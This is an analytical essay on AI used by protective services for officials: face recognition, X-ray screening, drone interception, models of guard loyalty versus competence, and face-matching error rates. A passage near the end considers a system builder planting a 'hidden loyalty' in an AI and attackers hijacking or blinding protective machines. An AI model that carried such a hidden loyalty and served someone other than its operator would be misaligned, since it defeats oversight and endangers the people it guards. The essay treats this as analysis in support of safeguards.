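# Capability and control in the AI that governments use to protect officials

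## What protective services do and where they use AI

A protective service is a state body that guards officials and the places where they live and work. The best known is the US Secret Service, which began in 1865 as a Treasury division that hunted counterfeiters. It still hunts counterfeiters as well as guarding the president, and it employs about 8,000 people. In the 2023 fiscal year it had 33 protectees (the people a service guards) and covered more than 5,000 of their trips, according to the *Message from the Director* that opens its annual report for that year. South Korea also has a protective service, the Presidential Security Service.

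Both services now use or develop artificial intelligence for parts of this work, such as recognising faces, sorting threats, screening bags and catching drones. This raises separate questions about whether the software works and who can restrain the people running it. The second question is awkward because a protective service works beside the most powerful people in the state and takes orders from some of them.

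### The work, from advance to attack

Most protection happens before the protectee arrives. An advance team inspects the site, the routes and the surroundings, and plans where officers will stand. Sean Curran, the Secret Service's director, told reporters in July 2026 that if the president visited one site a hundred times, the service would send a hundred advance teams, because the site changes between visits, according to WTOP News' *Secret Service warns of high threat levels before White House Correspondents’ Dinner* (2026). Large events take much longer to prepare. The service usually has about a year to plan for one, but it had three months for the US-Africa Leaders Summit of December 2022, which brought heads of state from 44 nations to Washington. The plan included anti-climb fences, checkpoints around the convention centre, posts at hotels and a communications centre shared by several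 agencies.

Every advance includes protective intelligence, the work of finding and assessing people who may attack a protectee. Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks* describes the usual steps. The Protective Intelligence Division first checks a report against its database of past and open cases to see whether it matches a known person or an earlier pattern. Investigators then search criminal and intelligence records, gather what they can from social media companies, and interview people around the subject, including doctors and the local police. They are trying to establish whether the subject has both the intent and the ability to do harm. Stalking, fixation, a growing grievance or an unusual interest in violence can bring someone to the service's attention even without an explicit threat.

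The service handles thousands of cases a year, though the figures are imprecise. It counted 7,476 protective intelligence investigations in fiscal 2023. In July 2026 its officials cited roughly 10,000 cases since January, and Curran gave the same round number in an October broadcast, CBS News' *Secret Service confronts rise in threats to protectees*. A case is an open file on someone, which is much less serious than an attempted attack.

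At the site, officers screen people at checkpoints, usually with magnetometers (walk-through metal detectors). During the first White House Correspondents' Dinner of 2026, an armed person reached a checkpoint at the Washington Hilton, about 120 yards from the podium. Curran thinks the system worked. He said the service expects dangerous people to turn up at the screening line and puts response teams there for that reason. CBS News described the same event as a shooter breaching the security perimeter. The two accounts differ partly over where the perimeter begins. Curran said he would have liked it much further out, but that closing streets, hotels and businesses has drawbacks.

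Close protection is the last layer of security, in which agents stay within reach of the protectee and put their own bodies in the way of an attack. When Thomas Crooks fired eight rounds at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, Curran was among the agents who shielded Donald Trump. An intelligence analyst may have days to think about a file, but these agents have a second or two, which limits how much they can supervise a machine.

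### Who commands, and who may inspect

Title 18 of the U.S. Code, as it stood in 2024, puts the Secret Service under the direction of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Everyone in the service may report only to its director, who reports directly to the secretary. The secretary sits in the president's cabinet, so the service indirectly answers to the main person it protects. The president can also directly order protection for distinguished foreign visitors and decide which gatherings count as special events of national significance, though he must tell Congress each year which ones he chose and on what criteria. The law also lets the service spend money on confidential emergencies with no accounting beyond a certificate from the secretary.

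Civilian oversight is supervision of a security body by legislatures, courts, auditors and civilian officials outside its chain of command. In the United States, one such overseer is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO reviewed the rules for surveillance technology at the Secret Service and two other Homeland Security agencies, and found that the rules did not always address key privacy protections. The department publishes privacy impact assessments, which describe an agency's plans to the public, but GAO said employees also need policies that explain how to carry out those plans with the particular tool they are using.

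GAO also examined protection itself in a September 2026 report. It counted 83 security incidents over eleven fiscal years and found that the Secret Service updated its protective policies after 25 of them, according to STL.News' *Secret Service Faces Rising Threats and Policy Gaps* (2026). GAO did not conclude that all 83 called for a change. Audits like these examine an agency closely, but they tend to be published long after the events they cover.

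A legislature can be quicker to hold a secretive protective service to account, even over a petty theft. In Taiwan, where the National Security Bureau runs presidential protection, a guard was suspected of stealing signed baseballs during a security sweep of a stadium before the president's visit. A lawmaker asked the bureau's head, Tsai Ming-yen, about it at a committee hearing on an unrelated subject. Tsai answered that three people now faced prosecution, as 聯合新聞網 reported in *3名總統特勤涉簽名球竊案 國安局：皆2大過汰除送辦*.

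### The known uses of AI

Four uses by the US Secret Service are public:

- It has a tool that deciphers licence plates in poor-quality photographs and video, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency*.
- Its investigators may run pictures of unknown people through other agencies' face-recognition systems, as Biometric Update's *New PIA for US Secret Service's use of facial recognition raises questions* describes, and it is testing a face-scanning application, which The Star's *US Secret Service testing face-scanning app to probe, stop threats* (2026) covers.
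- It uses AI in threat analysis, where its technology chief sees a role for software in finding links between scattered pieces of information, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI offers Secret Service unique mission enhancements, official says*.
- It has a drone interceptor that uses AI and radar and catches its target in a net, according to CBS News' *Secret Service's deputy head says drone swarms are a "huge problem"*.

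South Korea's Presidential Security Service has announced two:

- It is developing software that examines X-ray images at checkpoints and warns the screener of hazardous items.
- Since mid-February 2026 its staff have had a generative AI system that answers questions from the service's own files on a closed network, as 서 reported in *대통령 경호 ‘생성형 AI’ 도입…“과학적 의사결정 체계 구축”*.

None of the AI on either list replaces the agents around the protectee. Most of it helps people look through more material than they could alone, and small tools can matter more than they seem to. For example, once software has made out a blurred number plate, an investigator can look for where else the car has been. GAO reported that the Secret Service, like the two other agencies it reviewed, has agreements to query privately run plate readers across the country.

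The Secret Service plans to do more of this, using its own staff. In March 2026 Chris Kraft, its chief information officer and chief AI officer, described a new programme to embed AI specialists across the agency. It starts with ten members, who will work on one unit's problem and then move to another's, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. They will improve existing tools and look for new uses, including better identification of counterfeit money. Kraft wants them to be federal employees so that the agency has expertise of its own, not only through contractors. His model is the AI Corps he led at the Department of Homeland Security, which had 50 positions at its height and drew more than 14,000 applications. Reports suggest that it has since disbanded. In-house experts should help the service build better systems and understand the ones it buys.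 However, they do little for outside supervision, because by law they answer to the director like everyone else in the service.

South Korea's X-ray project is the better documented of its two. The Presidential Security Service holds two US patents on the technique, which covers the use of X-ray equipment to detect substances such as sulphuric acid and the algorithms behind it, according to The Korea Herald. The patent office completed registration in January 2026, after about three years. The developers trained the system on data covering some 600,000 kinds of hazardous item, as 임 (2026) reported in *대통령경호처 'AI X-ray' 기술, 美 특허 등록…"관련 산업 발전 기여 기대"*. The wider project began in 2022, includes a simulator for training screeners, and should finish this year, with field trials at state institutions and other important facilities from 2027. Hwang In-kwon, the service's chief, says that screening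 now depends entirely on the operator's experience and skill, and that he wants technology to make up for that. It may well do so, but neither news account gives an error rate. A patent shows that a method is new, but it is very little evidence of how often the method misses a dangerous liquid or flags a harmless one.

Disclosure in the United States is broader but uneven. Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security listed 238 for 2025, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The border and immigration agencies account for 78 of those 86, leaving eight for the rest of the department, including the Secret Service, although some Secret Service tools may be listed under other headings. The inventories also depend on agencies reporting honestly. In February 2025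 the department's inspector general found that the department had at first left out 66 uses, including a face-recognition system at the immigration agency.

Taiwan's published budget items give too little detail to show whether the National Security Bureau will buy AI to guard candidates in the 2028 presidential election. The bureau's plans include 36 vehicles, ballistic vests, bulletproof briefcases and armoured lecterns, as 聯合新聞網 reported in *強化2028總統大選維安 國安局編列警備車、防彈背心預算*. The vests, briefcases, lecterns and glass screens account for all of the NT$16.2 million set aside for protective, medical and detection equipment, so that line has no room for AI. The bureau could still pay for software from another part of its budget.

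### Capability, operator control and legal control

Three properties of these systems are easy to confuse. Capability is how well a system performs its protective task, including under attack and time pressure. The operator is the agency or officer who runs the system and gives it instructions. Operator control is the operator's power to direct, correct and stop the system. Legal control is the power of law and outside institutions to limit what the operator can do with the system.

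Suppose the service puts a camera above the magnetometers at a checkpoint like the one at the Hilton. The camera compares each face with a watch list and alerts an officer when it finds a likely match. The service has about as much control over this system as an operator can have, because it writes the list and decides how close a resemblance has to be, and the officer can overrule any alert or switch the camera off.

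Suppose a senior official adds a newspaper columnist who has been rude about the president to the watchlist. The camera identifies her, the officer turns her away, and the software has done what its operator wanted. Her protection would have to come from outside the software. A statute could restrict who goes on the list, an auditor could read it, and she could have a right to learn why the officer refused her and to challenge the refusal in court. If none of these safeguards exists, there is almost no legal control, however many override buttons the officer has, and a more accurate camera only makes it harder for her to get past.

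The first of two tensions is that more capable AI may leave operators with less control. In Federal News Network's *Power in modern automation* (2026), Kraft described AI agents (software that carries out a series of steps by itself) that would take minor actions automatically and send bigger ones to a person for approval. He was discussing what federal agencies could do, not a system that the Secret Service already runs. Each automated action happens faster but with less supervision. The service gains little by skipping approval for a threat file that can wait until morning, but it might gain a great deal when a drone is seconds away.

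Kraft also values these tools because they can perceive things that people cannot, but that makes human review harder. A screener who sees nothing odd in an X-ray image that the software has flagged can open the bag, while an analyst who gets a warning drawn from thousands of scattered records has no similarly direct way to check it. Kraft puts much of his emphasis on testing that shows how a system reaches its results. If that testing works, a service could get a better system and more control over it.

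The second tension is that operator control without legal control makes misuse easier. To keep the columnist out by hand, the official would need the cooperation of several people, any of whom might ask for the order in writing, stall or call a newspaper. With a camera that obeys perfectly, he needs fewer accomplices. This is an argument from how obedient systems work, not a finding about either service. But it means that an engineer who makes a system easier to direct and correct, which is normally a gain in safety, also makes it more useful to an official who wants to abuse it.

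## Why rulers have traded competence for loyalty in their guards

The official who wanted the columnist kept out had to worry that a guard might refuse, but rulers have usually had a worse fear, that a guard might turn on them. Machiavelli warned in *The Prince* that a prince cannot trust an excellent mercenary captain, who will want greatness for himself, and that a bad captain will ruin the prince anyway.

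A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The related loyalty-competence trade-off concerns individuals. A more competent subordinate protects a ruler better but is also more dangerous if disloyal, so a nervous ruler may prefer a mediocre one.

Nearly all the research on trading competence for loyalty is about armies and dictators, and it consists of theory and historical data on coups. It applies to bodyguards only by analogy, although presidential guards appear in it as a counterweight to the army. Coups were a real danger to rulers. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9 per cent of all changes of leader worldwide. In dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional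 changes of leader.

### Three models of a disloyal guard

According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin were the first to model the trade-off in autocracies, in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). The players are a ruler, an enemy and a vizier, the subordinate whose job is to deal with the enemy. The ruler decides how competent a vizier to hire and what to pay him. The vizier, who knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, then either counters the threat or betrays the ruler by doing nothing.

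Ability in this model means judgement. An able vizier can tell a weak enemy from a strong one, so he also knows when betrayal would benefit him, and the ruler has to pay him more to stay loyal. A less able vizier is cheaper and safer, but the ruler still avoids complete fools, because a vizier who cannot judge the enemy's strength will waste resources on the wrong threats. In a later column about the paper, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called it a "toy model", like the simplified atom in a school physics lesson. He thought such models were poor at precise forecasts but good at illustrating recent events.

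McMahon and Slantchev object that this kind of ability has nothing to do with winning fights. If an incompetent vizier also makes the enemy more likely to win, saving money on his pay looks much less attractive. In their own model, ability helps a general fight both outsiders and the ruler.

The ruler chooses the general's social group, his ability and the resources he commands. His group determines the benefit b that he draws from the existing order, and his ability multiplied by his resources gives his strength, s. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, which reduces his payoff by c whether or not it works. Finally, whoever is in charge faces an outside threat of size T. A force of strength s beats an opponent of strength t with probability s/(s + t), and the ruler's own defences have strength 1. Anyone who loses a fight gets nothing, and a general who takes power and keeps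 it gets 1.

A loyal general can therefore expect b × s/(s + T). A rebel has to win twice, so he can expect s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T), minus c, the cost of the coup. A bigger threat shrinks what both stand to win by the same factor but doesn't change c, so if the threat is big enough, rebellion stops being worth it.

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25, c = 0.30 and a general 16 times as able as the ruler. Working through their formulas with those values gives the following:

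- **A threat of 1.** The ruler would like a general of strength 3, who would beat the threat three times in four. But he would expect about 0.26 from a coup and 0.19 from loyalty, so he would rebel. She cuts his strength to about 2.2, where he is just willing to stay loyal, and her chance of surviving drops from 0.75 to 0.69.
- **A threat of 4.** She would like a general of strength 4. He would expect 0.10 from a coup and 0.125 from loyalty, so she can arm him fully, although her chance of surviving is now only 0.50.

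When both sides know the size of the threat, no coups occur in the model. The ruler always hires the ablest general available and, if she has to, keeps him short of weapons. She has no reason to hire a less able one, because she pays for resources but not for ability. This result directly contradicts Egorov and Sonin.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that coups happen because generals know more about threats than rulers do, so the two can disagree about how large a threat is. Using the same numbers, if the ruler arms her general for a threat of 4 and the real threat is 1, he rebels, and his coup succeeds four times in five. If she arms him for a threat of 1 and the real threat is 4, he stays loyal but beats the threat only about 35 per cent of the time, rather than 50 per cent.

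Generals can fight for the ruler or depose him, and Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) adds a third option, which is to stand aside and let an uprising or a rebellion win. Paine models a dictator, his military and a movement of outsiders. The dictator chooses between a competent military and a coup-proof one. Competent militaries often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to save the dictator. Paine thinks this frightens dictators more than the risk of a coup does. In his model, dictators choose competence only in narrow circumstances, and a competent military is loyal only when the outsiders are radical enough to threaten the whole elite.

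Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* compares a professional army with a personalist one, whose members owe their positions to the ruler. The personalist army defends him better against outsiders who are not revolutionary, because its members would do badly under anyone else. Against such threats, he does not have to choose between loyalty and competence. A strong revolutionary threat pushes him towards a professional army and makes a coup more likely.

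Much of the disagreement between these models comes from what they assume happens to the guard after the ruler falls. McMahon and Slantchev assume that a defeated general gets nothing. In their example, a loyal general facing a threat of 4 has an expected payoff of 0.125, so he would do better to stand aside if the rebels offered him more than that. With the same force against a threat of 8, he expects only about 0.083, so a smaller offer would be enough. If rebels can reward the guard for standing aside, a graver threat can weaken his loyalty, which is the reverse of McMahon and Slantchev's result.

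Neither assumption about the guard's future holds everywhere. A dictator's relatives in the palace guard will probably fall with him, but a conscript army probably will not. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) also bases its model on what a subordinate could get elsewhere. A democratic protective service is an extreme case, since it is supposed to outlast every president it guards. Paine's dictator fears a professional force because it can outlast him, which is most of the reason a constitutional state has one.

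### Evidence from armies and coups

Saddam Hussein is often cited as a dictator who preferred loyal officers to competent ones. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, his commanders advanced so slowly that the Iranian army, still in disarray after the revolution, had time to recover. Hussein replaced many of these commanders, and the army improved. If he tolerated able generals only because of the war, we would expect him to have removed them when it ended in 1988.

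McMahon and Slantchev tested this by following the careers of the 27 men who served under Hussein in the high command in 1987 and 1988. By 1990 or 1991, 11 still held the same post and 8 had been promoted. Two had retired, one had died in combat and another in an accident, and the fate of the other four is unknown. Even if Hussein purged all four, he kept 19 of the 25 who were still alive, or 76 per cent.

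They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. It covers one country for about two years, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so there was hardly a long peace in which an able general might have become a liability. The early appointments are also a problem for their model. They argue that Hussein sincerely mistook membership of his Baath party for military ability. Rulers in the model can see ability directly, so it cannot account for the mistake, as they admit.

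The statistical evidence is hard to interpret because several theories predict the same pattern. McMahon and Slantchev point to two studies that found fewer coups in countries that were at war or in a crisis. This fits their model, since there is little doubt about the threat during a war. It also fits the simpler explanation that an army at the front has fewer chances to attempt a coup.

Jonathan Powell (2012) found that higher military spending did not make coups more likely to succeed, which seems to count against any model in which a stronger army is more dangerous. McMahon and Slantchev reply that his figures combine salaries and pensions with spending on weapons. Better pensions make soldiers happier with the government but do little to help them overthrow it.

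Besides choosing their generals carefully, rulers usually take measures that make a coup harder or less tempting, which political scientists call coup-proofing. Muammar Qaddafi, who had come to power in a coup, deliberately kept the Libyan army weak. Syria gave its first advanced T-72 tanks to units under commanders who were Alawites, the same sect as the ruling Assad family, and some of those commanders were Assads.

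Another method is counterbalancing, in which the ruler sets up presidential guards, militarised police or militias to check the regular army. Counterbalancing is the topic in the coup literature closest to protective services. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, used new data on many countries' security forces over time, along with sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where the army had such rivals.

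Rival forces might defeat a coup because the plotters cannot coordinate across so many organisations, or because some soldiers have a reason to resist. De Bruin found that resistance explained most of the effect. Counterbalancing therefore depends mainly on soldiers who refuse to take part when a coup begins.

Setting up rival forces also has costs. De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, uses data on security forces in 110 countries. She argues that rival forces breed resentment in the regular army, which can provoke new coup attempts, and that armed resistance to a coup can turn it into a civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* praises her thorough treatment of such consequences.

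Researchers disagree about whether counterbalancing stops coups from starting. Powell found that coup-proofing institutions such as parallel forces made coups both less likely to happen and less likely to succeed. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He thought this was consistent with her findings, but wanted to know how they would change if counterbalancing were measured differently. On this evidence, a rival guard is better at defeating coups than at deterring them.

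None of these countries was chosen because it resembles the United States. De Bruin told Hamilton College, where she teaches, that she had never expected anyone to find her book relevant to the United States. The logic of the models carries over to a stable democracy much more than the frequencies do.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Guard quality, q, runs from 0 for a useless guard to 1 for a perfect one. The chance of an outside attack is 0.3, and the guard stops it with probability q, so the ruler survives outside attackers with probability 0.7 + 0.3q. The guard betrays the ruler with probability kq², where k is a number that sets how dangerous an able guard is. The ruler has to survive both, so the chance of survival is

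(0.7 + 0.3q)(1 − kq²).

| Guard quality (q) | Dangerous guards (k = 0.2) | Mostly loyal guards (k = 0.02) | No betrayal (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At k = 0.2, the ruler does best with a guard of quality 0.73 and survives with probability 0.82. A better guard would stop more attackers, but the extra risk of betrayal would outweigh that benefit. When k is below about 0.13, the ruler should hire the best guard available. At k = 0.02, for example, the ruler survives with probability 0.98.

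Even with dangerous guards, the ruler gains only about two percentage points by choosing the mediocre guard over the perfect one. A dictator who hires incompetent guards has probably reduced competence well past the point where doing so helps him.

The size of the threat matters too. If the chance of an attack rises from 0.3 to 0.5 or more, the ruler should hire the best guard even at k = 0.2, because a poor guard is now too great a risk. McMahon and Slantchev would add that the guard himself becomes more loyal when he knows the threat is grave, which in this example would mean a lower k. They would also object that the ruler in this example can choose only how competent her guard is, whereas in their model she could hire the perfect guard and lock up some of his weapons.

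### What an obedient machine changes

An obedient machine has a k of zero, so greater competence no longer brings a risk of betrayal, and the ruler should buy the best system there is. This holds even though no real machine has a q of 1, because every improvement still helps the ruler.

But a guard who can betray a ruler can also refuse him, and that ability protects other people. In the example, suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the ruler gives an unlawful order, such as to detain an opposition candidate. A human guard refuses half the time and the machine never does. Suppose also that the public considers carrying out such an order as bad as the ruler's death. The public's score is then the ruler's chance of survival minus the chance that the order is carried out.

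With mostly loyal human guards, the ruler survives with probability 0.98 and the unlawful order goes ahead with probability 0.05, so the public's payoff is 0.93. With the machine, the ruler's survival probability rises to 1.00, but the order goes ahead with probability 0.10, and the public's payoff falls to 0.90. The ruler should therefore choose the machine, although the public is better off with human guards as long as they would refuse more than one unlawful order in five.

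When human guards are dangerous, however, the public gets 0.77 from the guard the ruler would choose and 0.90 from the machine, so both ruler and public should prefer the machine. The conflict between them is therefore greatest where human guards are already trustworthy. In a stable democracy, a machine would prevent little betrayal, and the public would lose a working check on the ruler.

The ruler and the public can also disagree about how good the machine should be. A more capable machine may carry out an unlawful order more thoroughly. Let q be how good the machine is, and D be how bad the order is compared with the ruler's death. If the harm grows in proportion to q, the public gains 0.3q from better protection and loses 0.1Dq from more thorough abuse. When D is above 3, the public is better off with a worse machine, while the ruler still wants the best one. Overturning an election could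 easily be more than three times as bad as losing one official.

The refusal rate of one half is the least certain figure here. Human guards do not reliably side with the law. In January 2025, South Korea's presidential guard blocked investigators who had come to arrest the president. Some guards will also refuse lawful orders. If human guards rarely refuse unlawful orders, the public loses very little when an obedient machine replaces them.

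De Bruin's finding suggests that replacing human guards with obedient machines may still weaken a ruler's protection against coups. Rival forces defeat coups because some of their members resist, which they can do only if they decide for themselves. If the machines in two drone units obey the same office, neither unit has anyone to resist, so putting the units under different commanders does not make them a check on each other.

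### Where the analogy breaks down

In all three models, the agent wants something. McMahon and Slantchev's ruler keeps her general loyal through his stake in the existing order, the punishment he would face if a coup failed, and limits on his supply of weapons. A drone interceptor has no stake in any order and does not fear prison, so rewards and punishments don't affect it. Only the limit on resources still works. A service can restrict what the machine is connected to and what it can do by itself, much as the ruler limits her general's weapons.

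A machine can also fail without a motive, by making a mistake. The trade-off between competence and loyalty doesn't apply to this kind of failure, because a better system should make fewer mistakes. While an able general is more dangerous to a ruler than a stupid one, greater accuracy makes a scanner better, at least as far as error goes.

An outsider can also break into the machine. In the worked example, the guard's betrayal is independent of the timing of an outside attack, but an attacker who has broken in will choose when the machine fails. If he has a 0.2 chance of blinding an otherwise perfect machine just before he strikes, the protectee survives with probability 0.94, because the blindness matters only if there is an attack. If he could use the machine itself as a weapon, with the same 0.2 chance and no need for any other attack, survival would fall to 0.80. The blinded machine resembles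 Paine's army that stands aside, and the hijacked one resembles a coup. The difference in survival is a good reason to set stricter limits on what a machine can do than on what it can see.

The system's builder does have interests. A company or a foreign government could give a system a hidden loyalty, meaning a disposition to serve someone other than its operator. The models apply again, with the builder in the general's place. Contracts and prosecution can influence a builder, though not a machine. But a supplier can usually sell to the next government too, so its motive to save the present one is weak, as Paine finds with a professional army.

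McMahon and Slantchev locate the real danger in who knows what about the threat, and machines could change that too. If the ruler and civilian overseers can see the same threat assessments as the guards, the guards lose some of the private knowledge that makes them hard to control. If only the guards can query the system, they gain more of that knowledge, and everyone else has to take their word for how much protection is needed.

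The ambition to rule is the part of the theory that fits machines worst. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the dictator's right-hand man can try to take his place. A checkpoint camera or a drone interceptor has no such ambition, but someone who controls enough of them might.

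## Identifying people by their faces

The power a checkpoint camera gives the people who control it depends mostly on whose faces they can search for. The US Secret Service's Helix system compares faces around the White House with a list compiled by the service's own staff. The service is also testing a phone app, Sentry, which searches government databases that include passport photographs. People get onto the Helix list only if they attract the service's attention, but anyone with a US passport is probably already in the databases Sentry searches.

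### From a photograph to a name

Face-recognition software finds the face in an image and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face. Two photographs of the same person should give similar templates, even if she has cut her hair in between. The software then compares the new template with a stored one and gives the pair a similarity score.

Developers of face recognition software choose their own scales for scoring how similar two faces are, and some scales run from 300 to 10,000, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests this software for the US government. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that both pictures show the same person. The operator picks a threshold on the developer's scale, and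 the software reports a match when a score reaches it.

Checking a claimed identity takes only one comparison. For example, a machine compares a traveller's face with the photograph in her passport.

Searching a database is harder, because the person has not claimed to be anyone. The software compares her face with every template in the gallery, the stored collection of templates and the names that go with them. It has to give a low score to every template except hers, if hers is there. It then returns a list of candidates. An officer decides whether one of them is the person in front of him and, if so, what to do.

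Detectives with a picture from a crime scene can skip the threshold and look through the closest faces, but the search will always return somebody, even when the right person isn't in the gallery. An aircraft boarding gate needs a strict threshold, because false alarms must be rare and staff can't review every passenger. An officer with a phone falls in between, because he wants an answer in seconds but can ask to see a driving licence.

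The software can make two kinds of mistake. A false match treats two different people as the same person, and a miss is a failure to recognise someone who is in the gallery. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. A protective service has reason to keep the threshold low, because missing an attacker is much worse than stopping a tourist, but a low threshold also means that more tourists are wrongly stopped.

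### Why the length of the list matters

Suppose that comparing two strangers' faces produces a false match with probability f. The software gets one comparison right with probability 1 − f, and it gets N independent comparisons right with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^N.

When N × f is small, the chance of a false match is roughly N × f, so doubling the list roughly doubles that chance. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the same formula. The middle column below uses an illustrative f of one in a million. The last column shows how small f must be to keep the chance of a false match at 1 per cent.

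| People on the list | Chance of a false match if f is one in a million | f needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 200 million | Almost 100% | 1 in 20 billion |

The number of pictures in the last row is realistic. Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that US immigration officers use, searches about 200 million pictures, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search would produce about 200 false matches, too many to be useful. The operator has to set a much stricter threshold and accept that the system will miss more of the people it should recognise.

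The formula assumes that every comparison is independent and equally likely to go wrong. This assumption fails for relatives, especially identical twins. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2 per cent of US live births in 2022, according to a presentation by Patrick Grother of NIST. A man's twin is unlikely to be on a list of 500 suspects but could easily be in a passport database.

Some algorithms also avoid the problem of scale, at least partly. Most search software makes N separate comparisons, but NIST says that a significant minority does not, and that some of these algorithms keep the false-alarm rate steady as the gallery grows. They presumably miss more matches as a result. NIST illustrates the difference with one algorithm from SenseTime and another from NEC. NEC also supplies the matching technology for Mobile Fortify, so the table can't be used to predict how often that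 app fails. Finding that out requires testing the app on a gallery of the size it actually uses.

The number of false alerts also depends on how many people walk past. If 20,000 people pass a camera in a day and the chance of a false match in each comparison is one in a million, a list of 500 produces about 10 false alerts and a list of 10,000 produces about 200. Hardly any of the passers-by will be on either list, so most of the alerts will be wrong.

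A short list also limits misuse. To make a camera recognise a columnist who criticised the president, an official has to add her to the list, and an auditor can easily read 500 names. If the camera searches passport photographs, the official can identify her without adding anything, because her photograph is already there. Only a record of the search would reveal the misuse.

A short list misses attackers who aren't on it, but a bigger database helps with this only in some cases. An officer who searches passport photographs can learn that the man by the fence is called John Smith, but not that he is planning to shoot someone. The search is useful when Smith is already behaving oddly, or when his name leads to an old threat file that has no photograph. This is a fairly good reason to check faces from cameras that watch everyone against only a short list, and to keep the large databases for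 people whom an officer already has a reason to stop.

### Accuracy in tests and outdoors

The best software makes few mistakes with good pictures. In 2023 an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88 per cent of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, or all but about one in 830, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had again come first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and that it had improved significantly at matching visa and border photographs. This is a vendor's announcement about its own product, and a ranking doesn't show how often the best algorithm fails.

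Mugshots are also easier to match than most pictures a protective service takes. The best photographs in NIST's tests of demographic differences come from application offices, where an attendant uses a dedicated camera and the subject faces forward without glasses. The border photographs in the same tests have turned heads, poor cropping and bad exposure. Misses depend strongly on image quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, and Grother has raised the possibility that poor images cause false matches too. An officer's phone picture of someone on a pavement is probably closer to the border photographs, and a picture from a camera high on a building may be worse than either. The mugshot results are therefore probably close to the best a protective service can expect.

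False matches are also much more common for some groups than for others. In 2019 NIST found that false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often differed by a factor of less than three. With good photographs, false-match rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for eastern Europeans. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not show the same large gap between Asian and white faces when they compared one photograph with another. Grother thought their training data might be the reason, though NIST had not studied causes.

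NIST's guide of December 2025 shows that some software still has large gaps between groups. In one example, East Asian women set off false alarms about 200 times as often as eastern European women. In another comparison, the rate for West African women was about 19 times that for eastern European women. But the guide also has an example where no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women, so a careful buyer can avoid the largest gaps.

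The size of each gap depends partly on who was in the gallery. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 eastern European women, so the software had about 3.4 times as many chances to confuse an East Asian woman with someone from her own group. If most false matches happen within a group, correcting for this cuts the gap from 200 to about 60. The gallery held 10,675 West African women, so the same correction raises their gap from 19 to about 50. These figures are rough because false matches between groups also occur, but they suggest that an unbalanced gallery can understate a gap as well as exaggerate one.

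An operator usually has to use one threshold for everybody. Suppose that threshold produces a false-match rate of one in a million for one group and a rate 60 times higher for another. If each woman is compared with a list of 10,000 people from her own group, a woman in the first group has a 1 per cent chance of a false match at each search, and a woman in the second has a 45 per cent chance. With a list of 500, the chances are 0.05 per cent and 3 per cent. The shorter list makes it much less likely that an innocent person will be stopped at a checkpoint because of a false match, although the system is still unfair to the second group.

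### Mobile Fortify in the field

The closest thing to field evidence on Sentry comes from immigration policing. Customs and Border Protection developed the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify from technology it already used at ports of entry, and Border Patrol agents near the southern border had it first. Officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) now use it far from any border. Officials said they had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*.

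The best-documented error happened in Oregon. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, from a border official's testimony, that officers scanned a detained woman's face and got two different names, both wrong. ICE had told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" answer about someone's immigration status that should outweigh a birth certificate. A second scan can reveal an error by returning a different name, but an officer who believes the app is definitive has no reason to try one, and people tend to defer to machines anyway.

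One case is not enough to estimate the app's error rate. If the app gave a wrong name once in every thousand uses, it would misidentify about 100 people in 100,000 uses, but nobody outside the government can say whether the true number is higher or lower. Officials say the app has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. That could be true even though the app misidentified the woman in Oregon, because officers without it also make mistakes. To settle the question, the department would have to publish how often the app returns a wrong name and how often officers act on it.

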